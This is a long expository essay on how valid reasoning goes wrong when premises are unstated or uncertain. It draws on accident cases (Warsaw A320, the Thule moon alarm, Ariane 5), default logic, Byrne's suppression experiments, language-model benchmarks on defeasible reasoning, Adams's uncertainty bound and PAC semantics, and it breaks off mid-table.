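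The Main Commission calculated that at its average deceleration of 2.1 m/s² the aircraft needed about 310 m more runway. If that deceleration had begun at the first touch, at 170 knots, the aircraft would have stopped in about 1,820 m of the 2,030 m it had left. This rough figure is optimistic, because brakes grip poorly while the wings still carry much of the weight, but it suggests that the nine-second delay mattered a great deal. Even so, the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, including the decision to land with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. It listed the locking logic among the factors that had affected the crew's actions, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

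### The moon as a missile

A definition can also be too wide. In autumn 1960, the US Air Force began operating a radar station at Thule in Greenland, built to detect Soviet missiles heading for North America. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the warning system. On 5 October, days after the station began operating, the moon rose into its beams. At the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time.

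McManus (1996), a technician at the station, writes in the memoir *BMEWS* that the designers had apparently not considered that the radar beams would reach the moon and return. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that the echoes took 2.6 seconds to arrive but looked the same on the screens as echoes from much nearer missiles.

A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. A delay of 0.03 seconds corresponds to an object 4,500 km away. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds and times each echo from the latest pulse. An echo from the moon that arrives 2.59 seconds after its own pulse arrives 0.03 seconds after the latest one, since 64 intervals take 2.56 seconds. The radar then calculates that the moon is 4,500 km away.

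The system in effect classified any strong echo in its beams as a missile unless it came from one of a few known sources of false alarms. The list of those sources did not include the moon, so the system classified the moon's echo as a missile. Applying the list more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

In the Thule case, unlike Schiaparelli's, people could check the system's conclusion before anyone acted on it. The system's computers were supposed to predict where incoming missiles would land, and they predicted no impact points. NORAD's staff therefore treated the alarm as false, and so did the US bomber command, as Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues also report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. They too reasoned validly that, since a real attack would produce impact predictions and there were none, this was not a real attack. *The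 Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) adds that officials at a hastily arranged conference considered facts that the system did not represent, namely that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York and that international tensions were not especially high.

Popular accounts of the episode are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the system's certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent, and McManus says the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters stayed locked for hours. These details are doubtful because neither appears in the two official histories, and Ray places the command centre of that period in a windowless building at an air base in Colorado. The official histories agree on the main points, so the alarm and its quick dismissal are well supported.

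Engineers soon modified the system to ignore echoes from the moon. Electrical interference from vehicles driving near the antennas then caused false alarms, and later satellites and their fragments did too. Each problem needed a separate fix. Thule also lacked the tracking radar that would help tell missiles from other objects. Budget limits had delayed that radar, and its construction began the same month.

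### An assumption carried over from Ariane 4

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of an assumption that had been true of its predecessor, Ariane 4. Lions (1996), who chaired the inquiry board, describes in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* how the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement, shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The two systems, one active and one a backup, had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

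The failure began in a routine that aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late hold, which happened once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

The routine calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The engineers had looked for conversions that could exceed such limits and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

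The conclusion about the horizontal value was true on Ariane 4, because that rocket's early trajectory could not push the value over the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the value grew in proportion to velocity and peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 (both are assumptions for illustration), it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5. The engineers' argument depended on a premise about the trajectory that became false when the software moved to the new rocket. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so no test of the units used that trajectory.

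When the value became too large, the conversion failed, and the software shut down the unit's processor, as it was designed to do after any error of this kind. This design made sense for random hardware faults, since the other unit would probably still be working. But here both units had sound hardware and the same unsuitable software. The backup stopped first, and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later.

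The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as measurements of the rocket's flight. The main computer used them to calculate a large correction for, in Lions' words, "an attitude deviation that had not occurred". It swivelled the engine nozzles, and the rocket veered, broke up and destroyed itself.

The main computer calculated correctly from the false premise that the unit's data still described the rocket's flight. A reader who takes R in a note to mean rain in a different town makes a similar mistake, reasoning correctly from an interpretation that no longer fits the symbols. The computer's error was separate from the engineers' mistake about the trajectory. If the unit had stopped without sending anything, the rocket would still have lost guidance, but the main computer would not have been steering by a diagnostic pattern.

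### What accident reports can establish

Reports like these are strong evidence for the chain of events. The Ariane investigators recovered both units near the launch site and read their memories. They then reproduced the failure by running the software on the ground with trajectory data from the flight. At Warsaw, the flight recorder logged the aircraft's speed every second, and the investigators used those speeds to calculate its position along the runway. The data Schiaparelli transmitted throughout its descent showed which internal states led to which commands.

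The reports are less conclusive about causes, because any of several changes might have prevented the accident. The Schiaparelli inquiry listed four root causes: the parachute model, the handling of saturation, weak planning for faults, and poor management of subcontractors and hardware acceptance. The last of these had left the flag's real duration unrecorded. Yet Tolker-Nielsen writes that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the other root causes would then probably never have been discovered.

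Accident reports can't show how often machines reason correctly from wrong internal states, because an inquiry usually follows a loss or a serious scare. If Schiaparelli had landed safely, engineers would have counted the mission as a success even though its software accepted negative altitudes. Estimating how often this happens would require records from uneventful operation, such as how often sensors saturate without consequence, or how many A320 landings included a harmless delay before the spoilers rose.

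## Conditions that premises leave unstated

Engineers at Thule had to keep adding exceptions to their warning system and could never be sure they had found the last one. Almost every useful rule about the physical world has this problem, even "if you turn the key, the car starts".

### The qualification problem

A car will not start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. It may not start if there is a potato in the tailpipe, a well-known example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy called the difficulty of stating all such conditions the qualification problem. He encountered this problem when he proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. A rule for crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, must state that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and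 that they fit each other. Adding further conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and McCarthy wrote that even then "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

A programmer could write the rule about the car in several ways:

- **"If you turn the key, the car starts."** This is false, so valid inferences from it will sometimes have false conclusions.
- **"If you turn the key, the battery is charged, there is fuel in the tank, the tailpipe is clear, and so on, the car starts."** With a complete list this would be true, but the driver would have to check every item before drawing any conclusion, and nobody can complete the list.
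- **"If you turn the key, the car starts unless something prevents it."** This is true, but McCarthy noted that a sentence of this kind, taken literally, conveys no information. It seems to mean only that the car starts unless it doesn't. A driver who wants to infer validly that the car will start must first show that nothing prevents it, which brings back the endless list.

Drivers turn the key anyway and expect the car to start. They assume nothing is wrong until they have a reason to think otherwise.

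People make the same assumption when they solve puzzles, usually without noticing. In one old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". He then suggests a helicopter, and he objects to the standard solution because the boat might have a leak.

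He has made no logical mistake. The standard solution does not follow from the text, because the text is also true in cases where the boat leaks. Other solvers rely on a convention that a puzzle contains only the objects it mentions or implies. The jester relied on a similar convention about inscriptions. McCarthy adds that if six people really came to a river bank with this problem, one would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

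### Conclusions that new information can remove

Classical logic provides no way to drop the assumption "nothing is wrong with the car" when new information contradicts it, because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose q follows from a set of premises A, and a larger set B contains everything in A. Any case that makes all of B true also makes all of A true, and therefore makes q true, so q follows from B as well.

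If a reasoner accepts that turning the key always starts the car, and that someone has turned the key, it can validly infer that the car starts. This conclusion still follows after the reasoner learns that the battery is flat. If the reasoner also accepts that a car with a flat battery doesn't start, its premises contradict each other. Every sentence then follows validly from the premises, because they cannot all be true together.

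Default reasoning allows a reasoner to withdraw the conclusion instead. The standard example, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) discuss in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, is that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. Anyone who then learns that Tweety is a penguin should take this back. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave such inferences an exact form. A default rule has three parts:

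A : B / C

It means that if the reasoner accepts A, and B is consistent with everything it accepts, it may conclude C. Often B and C are the same sentence, as in this rule for the car:

the key has turned : the car starts / the car starts

Suppose the reasoner also accepts, as an ordinary premise, that a car with a flat battery does not start. The example then runs as follows:

1. The reasoner learns that the key has turned.
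2. Nothing it accepts implies that the car will not start, so "the car starts" is consistent with the rest. The default rule applies, and the reasoner concludes that the car starts.
3. It learns that the battery is flat.
4. It validly infers that the car does not start. "The car starts" is no longer consistent with what it accepts, so the default rule no longer applies, and the reasoner withdraws its earlier conclusion.

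The flat battery is a defeater, which is new information that justifies withdrawing a conclusion. The inference in line 2 was reasonable given what the reasoner knew, but it was not valid, because the key can turn without the car starting. Default reasoning does not guarantee a true conclusion from true premises, but it gives the reasoner a conclusion to act on and a way to withdraw it.

A defeater can remove the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a set of computer-checked problems in this kind of reasoning, uses a system that classifies attacks on an argument by their target. An attack can *undermine* a premise (the key turned only halfway), *rebut* a conclusion (the battery is flat, so the car does not start) or *undercut* the step between them. In an example of undercutting, a driver who learns that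 a mechanic has disconnected the ignition switch no longer has reason to expect the key to start the car, though the mechanic may be about to start it another way.

Schiaparelli's saturation flag was an undercutting defeater because it meant the sensor's output was no longer good evidence of how fast the module was turning.

### Conflicting defaults and unwritten exceptions

Default rules can contradict one another. Kirkpatrick and Sterken give the standard case, known as the Nixon diamond. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In Reiter's logic, a reasoner that applies the rule about Quakers first concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the rule about Republicans. If it starts with the rule about Republicans, it reaches the opposite conclusion. A cautious reasoner accepts only conclusions that follow no matter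 which rule it applies first, so it concludes nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

Some conflicts between rules can be resolved by favoring the more specific rule. "Penguins don't fly" should override "birds fly" because all penguins are birds. This doesn't work for Nixon, since neither of his groups, Quakers and Republicans, contains the other.

A designer can also rank the rules. In the system that Michael describes in *Cognitive Reasoning and Learning Mechanisms*, stronger rules override weaker ones, and direct observation overrides all rules. If two conflicting rules apply and neither outranks the other, the system draws neither conclusion. It learns its rules from experience and ranks rules higher if they gather enough support sooner, because they should have fewer exceptions. Such a ranking is a further assumption about the world, and it can be wrong in a new situation.

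Unstated exceptions are a harder problem. Suppose the reasoner lacks the premise that a car with a flat battery does not start. When it learns that the battery is flat, it still concludes that the car will start, because nothing it accepts implies otherwise. Reiter's consistency test does not detect the error, because it only compares the reasoner's sentences with one another. Schiaparelli's software likewise lacked a rule connecting its radar echoes with its attitude estimate.

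McCarthy's own method, circumscription, has the same limit. It lets a reasoner conjecture that nothing can prevent an action except things whose existence follows from the facts at hand. McCarthy acknowledged that the conjecture is correct only if those facts include everything relevant. He suggested that a program could act on the conclusion at once or, more cautiously, look for further facts first.

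McCarthy thought probabilities could not replace default rules, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have thought of bridges and sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. His objection is less convincing for the car, because a driver can count how often it has started without knowing any of the reasons it might fail. If it started on 990 of the last 1,000 mornings, 99 percent is a sensible estimate for tomorrow. But the estimate still has an unstated condition, that tomorrow will be like those mornings, which may not hold for a driver who has just moved somewhere much colder.

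A reasoner can also look for the missing exception after a prediction fails. *ABD* (2026) tests this ability in language models by giving them default rules and small artificial worlds in which observations conflict with those rules, then asking for a further rule that picks out the exceptions. A program checks the answer. The stronger models soon produced mostly acceptable rules, so the benchmark also rewards rules that declare few exceptions. This matters because a rule that made everything an exception would never conflict with an observation but would also predict nothing.

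### The essay and the library

The psychologist Ruth Byrne showed in 1989 that people also stop drawing a conclusion when they hear of a further condition. She gave college students simple problems about a woman who may study late. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) gives the three conditionals, which were in substance:

- If she has to write an essay, she will study late in the library.
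- If she has to read textbooks, she will study late in the library.
- If the library stays open, she will study late there.

One group saw only the conditional about the essay. A second group saw that conditional and the one about textbooks, and a third saw it and the one about the library staying open. Each group then received a fact, such as "She has an essay to write", and had to decide what followed. The table shows how often participants drew each conclusion, as *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports.

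| Further fact | Conclusion | Essay only | Essay and textbooks | Essay and open library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay | She will study late | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| She will not study late | She has no essay | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| She has no essay | She will not study late | 46% | 4% | 63% |
| She will study late | She has an essay | 71% | 13% | 54% |

The top row shows results for modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P. When the essay was the only condition, 96 percent of people drew the conclusion, but only 38 percent did after reading that the library might matter. The percentages come from different groups, so they do not show individuals changing their minds. All of them correspond to whole numbers out of 24 (23 of 24 is 96 percent, and 9 of 24 is 38 percent), so each is probably based on only about 24 answers. Even so, the drop is too large to be due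 to chance.

The title of Byrne's paper, *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals*, is accurate if the premises are read literally. The open-library group had all the premises of the essay-only group plus one more. The conclusion still followed by monotonicity, but most of the group did not draw it. If people applied modus ponens automatically to every sentence of the form "if P then Q", the extra sentence would have made no difference.

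The psychologist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen explain the result differently. They distinguish reasoning *to* an interpretation, in which a person decides what the sentences mean and what logic governs them, from reasoning *from* that interpretation, in which the person then derives conclusions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction. On this account, participants took the conditional about the essay to mean "if she has an essay and nothing prevents her, she will study late", and the sentence about the library reminded them of something that could prevent her. Under that interpretation, "she has an essay" does not imply that she will study late, so the participants were right not to conclude it.

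The rest of the table supports this account. Suppose people in the open-library group took the premises to mean that she studies late exactly when she has an essay and the library is open. Because the library may be closed, they can't conclude that she will study late from knowing that she has an essay, or that she has no essay from knowing that she will not study late. But they can conclude that she will not study late if she has no essay, and that she has an essay if she studies late. So the percentages should be low in the top two rows and higher in the bottom two, as they are.

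The textbook group would naturally interpret the premises to mean that she studies late exactly when she has an essay or textbooks. This implies high percentages in the top two rows and low ones in the bottom two, again as observed. The idea that people simply stop using modus ponens does not explain the bottom rows.

A single interpretation for each group accounts for the pattern across four different problems, which weakens the objection that a researcher can always find some interpretation that makes an answer correct. It does not fit everybody, since more than a third of the open-library group still concluded that she would study late. Some participants probably took the sentences literally or assumed that the library would be open.

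Participants who took the conditional literally could also have had a good reason not to draw the conclusion. *Real Rules of Inference* (Loui, 1986) discusses the philosopher David Israel's remark that modus ponens is "one lousy policy" for deciding what to believe. Someone who believes P and "if P then Q" may have excellent reasons to reject Q. Holding both beliefs while rejecting Q is inconsistent, but logic does not require the person to accept Q rather than give up one of the premises.

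### Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden

Sometimes the unstated condition is a fact that everyone knows, such as that Stockholm is in Sweden. Suppose someone says that Anne is in either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. Disjunctive syllogism, the rule for inferring P from "P or Q" and "not Q", gives the conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, tested whether language models accept such conclusions.

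They built 12,800 problems of this kind from four templates, using capital cities and their countries, or categories and their members, such as brass instruments and the trumpet. Half the templates used disjunctive syllogism. The others used a version of modus tollens, the rule behind the second row of Byrne's table. An example is: if Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm; she is in Stockholm; therefore she is not in Sweden. Each problem had an ordinary partner that differed only in the country or category. In a disjunctive syllogism, for example, replacing Sweden with Germany makes it sensible to conclude that Anne is in Stockholm.

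Chan and colleagues counted a model as correct if it accepted the conclusion about Germany and rejected the one about Sweden. They also removed every city that any model failed to place in its country, so a model could not fail merely because it did not know where Stockholm is.

The seven models tested are from an older generation. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted the conclusion in all the ordinary problems but rejected it in only 15 percent of the Sweden-type problems. Google's Gemma 2 also got every ordinary problem right, but rejected the conclusion in only 7 percent of the Sweden-type problems. The best model, the small Llama 3 8B, answered both problems in a pair correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

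Were the models wrong? The researchers' questions included "Do the Premises entail the Conclusion?", and in classical logic the premises do. Adding the geographical fact does not change this, as monotonicity guarantees, but it brings out a contradiction:

1. Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden.
2. Anne is not in Sweden.
3. So Anne is in Stockholm.
4. Whoever is in Stockholm is in Sweden.
5. So Anne is in Sweden, which contradicts line 2.

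Given line 4, the statements in lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true, so a sensible listener would ask which one is mistaken. "Yes" is therefore a defensible answer about entailment, but a bad basis for a belief about where Anne is. In another, more telling test, Chan and colleagues introduced the second premise with the words "as a matter of fact" and asked whether the conclusion was correct, given the context and common-sense knowledge. GPT-4o still rejected only 32 percent of the conclusions.

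People seem to do better than the models at avoiding such conclusions. Chan and colleagues cite three psychological experiments, with 28, 80 and 41 participants, in which people generally avoided them when they recognised the contradiction. In the 41-participant experiment, people avoided them more often when they knew the places in question. But those experiments used a few dozen handwritten problems, so they do not provide a human score comparable to the models' percentages.

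Methods meant to make models more logical made this problem worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Ordinary problems | Sweden-type problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 66% |
| The same model after training on logic problems | 97% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with LogicLM | 95% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with SymbolicCoT | 91% | 10% |

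In LogicLM, the model translates the sentences into symbols and a separate program does the logic, while in SymbolicCoT the model does both. Both methods turn the Swedish and German problems into "A or B; not B". Because the two representations are identical, no rule of inference can give different answers, as with the robot in two identical-looking corridors. To distinguish the problems, the translation would have to include the premise that Stockholm is in Sweden, and the program would have to check for contradictions before reporting a conclusion.

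### Newer language models

Later tests found the same preference for formal rules in models trained to reason at length before they answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, all with public weights, on 200 problems. The models were nearly perfect on inferences that are both valid and acceptable in everyday reasoning. They also accepted almost every inference of the form "not P, so if P then Q", whatever Q says, such as "2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside". This is valid in classical logic, which counts "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false, but hardly anyone would say it in conversation.

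The researchers then told the models to answer as people naturally would. This helped only partly, and two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgment. When told to use strict formal logic, all four models did so almost completely. The study therefore measures which interpretation a model adopts more than whether it reasons correctly from it. Ozeki and colleagues also note that nobody has checked their labels for everyday acceptability against the judgments of a large sample of people.

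Kirkpatrick and Sterken found a related problem among 28 models from about 2023 and 2024. The best, Claude 3 Opus, gave the expected answer on 97 percent of uncontroversial default problems. But most either did not distinguish between what one may reasonably infer and what strictly follows, or treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", which allows no exceptions such as penguins.

Withdrawing a conclusion is a separate skill, which *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested. Models were given default rules about invented things, such as "Kitylu", so that they could not rely on remembered facts. New facts then arrived one at a time, and after each one the model judged whether a conclusion held. When GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had accepted a conclusion and a new fact undermined it, the model correctly changed its answer only 3.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised in 95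 percent of such cases that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but changed its answer in only 20 percent.

Longer reasoning can help a great deal, but it does not reliably solve the problem. With its thinking mode off, the model Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when new facts supported its conclusion than when they defeated it. Turning thinking on reduced the gap to about 1 point. However, GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points.

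*RuleWeaver* (2026) requires models to find and apply the relevant rules among 200 complex ones. The models did especially badly when a rule's application depended on exceptions, though most had their reasoning modes switched off. The problems in *ArgGYM* remain difficult even with reasoning on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45 percent of them, including 58 percent of the simplest third and 35 percent of the most complex third.

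Training can improve these scores. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fresh problems of the same kinds and rewarded it whenever a program confirmed its answer. Its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20 to 53 percent, and it improved even on more complex arrangements of rules than it had trained on. But each problem supplied the rules and facts that determined the correct answer, so the model learned to handle stated exceptions, not to recognize when one might be missing.

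## How small errors grow along a chain of valid steps

If a car starts on 99 percent of mornings, its driver takes only a small risk in assuming it will start today. But a plan for the day may depend on dozens of such assumptions, each with its own small risk. In work published from 1966 on, the philosopher Ernest Adams showed how much of this risk can carry over to the conclusion of a valid argument.

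### Adams's bound

The uncertainty of a statement, written u, is the probability that it is false. A statement with probability 0.99 therefore has uncertainty 0.01. Adams's result is that in a valid argument the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C,

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) describes a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. The student then meets Bright, who says he isn't lecturing, and infers that Dullard is. The notice board could be wrong and Bright could be lying, so neither premise is certain. But if each is 99 percent probable, the conclusion is at least 98 percent probable.

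The proof is short:

1. Because the argument is valid, the conclusion is false only in cases where at least one premise is false. So u(C) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false.
2. Adding up the uncertainties of the premises counts each such case at least once. It counts a case twice if two premises are false in it, and so on.
3. The sum is therefore at least as large as the probability that some premise is false, which is at least as large as u(C).

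Edgington illustrates the point with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, that lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true.

Line 1 of the proof assumes that the argument is valid. Suppose Mary is 90 percent likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80 percent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Then Mary is at least 70 percent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If the same figures are instead the chances of winning at tennis, we can't infer how likely Mary is to beat Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

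The number of steps does not appear in the formula. A conclusion derived from two premises, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of at least 0.98, whether the derivation takes one valid step or a thousand. Long chains become unreliable because they usually add uncertain premises. The table shows the effect when every premise has probability 0.99.

| Premises | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all premises are true, if errors are independent |
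|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.007 |

With a hundred premises, each with probability 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing, but the conclusion may still be probable. Its probability depends on how the errors are related. If all the premises come from one sensor that fails 1 percent of the time, the probability that they are all true is 0.99. If the errors are independent, it is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. In the worst case, no two errors occur together. For example, if there are a hundred equally likely situations and each makes a different premise false, the probability that all the premises are true is zero.

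Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state that this worst case is always logically possible when an argument needs all of its premises. If each premise has uncertainty ε, a reasoner must therefore use fewer than 1/ε premises to have any guarantee about the conclusion. Assuming that errors are independent gives a better figure, but that assumption is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence. Adams and Levine call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion is probable only because of such an assumption.

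Reasoners can also protect themselves by drawing conclusions that do not need every premise. In an example from Adams and Levine, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 of them are Democrats" depends on every answer. The conclusion "at least 600 are Democrats" remains true unless 30 or more of the 629 answers are false. Suppose each answer has uncertainty 0.01. The expected number of false answers among the 629 is then 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21. This guarantees "at least 600" to 0.79 however the errors are related, whereas "exactly 629" has no guarantee. (If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 false answers is negligible.)

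### The lottery and the preface

A lottery is an example of errors that never occur together. Henry Kyburg presented the case in 1959, and Makinson (2012) quotes a later version in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The statement "ticket 1 will not win" has probability 0.999999, and if any merely probable statement deserves acceptance, this one does. The same is true for every other ticket. If a reasoner may also join accepted statements with "and", it must accept that no ticket will win, even though it knows that one will.

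The inference is valid, but the million uncertainties of 0.000001 add up to 1, so Adams's bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion. The problem comes from accepting each premise outright. Once the reasoner replaces "0.999999" with "accepted", it can no longer add up the uncertainties to tell when to stop.

Makinson had published a similar paradox in 1965, without knowing of Kyburg's work. A textbook author believes every statement in the book but admits in the preface that some errors must remain. These beliefs cannot all be true, since the preface contradicts the rest of the book taken together, but Makinson argued that the author is still rational. Suppose the book makes 1,000 statements, each with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent. The probability that the whole book is correct is then about 0.37, so the author is right to expect at least one mistake and also right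 to stand by each statement.

Kyburg concluded that a rational person can accept S and accept T without accepting "S and T". He rejected the alternative of accepting only what is certain, because it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Edgington prefers degrees of belief, which explain why joining two nearly certain beliefs is almost harmless while doing so a million times is not. Makinson proposes keeping the rule for "and" but treating it as "lossy", with a calculable loss at each use.

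Tracking the loss takes effort, and many systems don't do it. Makinson describes a "quick and dirty" approach, implicit in much of the literature on default reasoning, in which a reasoner treats any conclusion whose probability reaches some threshold as certain until something forces the reasoner to drop it. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and every premise has probability 0.99. A conclusion from five premises is guaranteed a probability of at least 0.95, so the reasoner stores it as accepted. A later argument combines this stored conclusion with four others, each derived from five further premises. The argument appears to have five nearly certain premises, but it depends on 25 uncertain ones, so its conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.75 or more.

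Makinson considers the approach coarse, though he grants that people who reason in their heads often have no alternative. A default reasoner can at least withdraw "the car starts" when it learns that the battery is flat. In the lottery, it has no reason to withdraw any particular premise, because no single premise looks doubtful and no new fact arrives before the draw.

### Learned rules that hold in most cases

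Adams's bound needs a probability for each premise. In *Robust logics* (2000), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant provided one for rules learned from examples. His approach, PAC semantics, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of how much a learner can conclude from a limited number of examples. PAC semantics measures how often a rule holds in the cases the reasoner meets, because a learned rule can't be expected to hold in every possible case, as a valid formula must.

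Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, calls a formula "(1 − ε)-valid" if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε in a case drawn from a probability distribution D. A rule that holds in 99 percent of cases is 0.99-valid. This further sense of "valid" applies to formulas, not inferences. The definition assumes nothing about how the facts within a case are related. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, stresses that the reasoner still uses ordinary logic, and that probability only describes how often its formulas are true.

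A learner can establish such a figure by testing the rule. According to Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, a given rule that passes

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

independent tests without a failure is (1 − ε)-valid, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, m is about 300. So 300 mornings on which the key starts the car would support the rule to 0.99, if the mornings were independent draws from D. The result covers only further cases from the same distribution, and a distribution shift removes the guarantee.

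The formula also assumes that the learner would notice a failure. If it notices each failure only with probability η, it needs 1/η times as many cases, so if half of all failures stay hidden, it needs 600 cases. If they all stay hidden, no number of cases is enough. Failures can easily stay hidden in practice. Juba mentions surveys in which people with unusual incomes or minority political opinions are less willing to answer, so a rule about income could fail mostly among people whose incomes the survey never records.

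Errors then add up under deduction exactly as Adams's bound implies. If formulas ψ₁ to ψₖ fail in at most ε₁ to εₖ of the cases respectively, any conclusion that follows validly from them fails in at most ε₁ + … + εₖ of the cases. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives the example of rules learned to 90 percent accuracy, which can justify a chained conclusion at about 80 percent if the distribution is reasonably stable. The 80 percent figure is for two rules; with ten, the error bounds add up to 100 percent, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero.

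Premises that are certain add nothing to the total error. Juba describes an aviary where all the birds fly unless they are penguins, and penguins eat fish. A visitor at feeding time sees that most of the birds do not eat fish. If 95 percent of the birds do not eat fish, and the other premises hold without exception, the visitor can conclude, without seeing any bird fly, that at least 95 percent of them can.

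Juba also proves that the sum of the rules' error rates is the best possible bound if one knows only those rates and no rule follows from the others. A reasoner that still has its examples can do better. Juba and Chakraborty (2015), in *Lecture 19*, analyse a method that doesn't use the separate error rates. For each example, it fills in the observed facts and checks whether the conclusion can be proved from them. The share of examples in which this succeeds is a direct estimate of how often the conclusion holds.

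Suppose a conclusion depends on a hundred rules, each of which fails in 1 percent of cases, and that they all fail in the same 1 percent. The error rates add up to 100 percent, so adding them guarantees nothing about the conclusion. With 738 examples in which the learner can observe whether the rules hold, the direct method guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the conclusion is true in at least 89 percent of cases. This works because the learner can see from the examples that the errors coincide, which the separate error rates don't reveal. But the method needs a new check for every new conclusion.

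### A million objects and one exception

These results all depend on what counts as a case. For Ge and Juba, a case is a whole world. The rule "all squirrels are grey" is 0.9-valid if 90 percent of worlds contain no squirrel of another colour, which is a much stronger claim than "90 percent of squirrels are grey". If each squirrel independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being another colour, all the squirrels in a forest of 1,000 will be grey only 37 percent of the time.

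Often, however, a reasoner has only one world to learn from, such as a single social network or database, and must measure how often a rule holds among its objects. In *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains*, Kuželka, Wang and colleagues (2018) pick a few objects at random and check whether the rule holds among them. They show that a rule can do almost perfectly on this test and still be disastrous to reason with.

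Their example has a million objects, c₁ to c₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, of which only c₁ is rare. The rule is "if X is rare, then Y is rare", for any X and Y. It makes no sense, but its score is excellent:

| Pairs of objects | Number | Is either object rare? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ and another object | 999,999 | yes | no |
| Two objects other than c₁ | 499,998,500,001 | no | yes |

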